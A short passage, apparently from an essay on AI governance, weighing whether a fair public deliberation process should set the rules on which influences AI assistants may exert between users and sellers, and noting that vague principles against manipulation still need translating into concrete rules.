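A fair process would make the choice of cuts more legitimate than if a company decided privately. It would also give a say to sellers and bystanders, who have none in a developer's terms of service. But deliberation tends to produce principles such as "assistants should not manipulate people", which the user and the seller could both endorse while disagreeing about whether a sales pitch counts as manipulation. Somebody would still have to translate the principle into a diagram and decide which arrows to remove. If assistants had already shaped what the participants wanted, the process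 would depend on the preferences it was meant to protect from that influence, which is a reason to settle the rules before such assistants are widely used.
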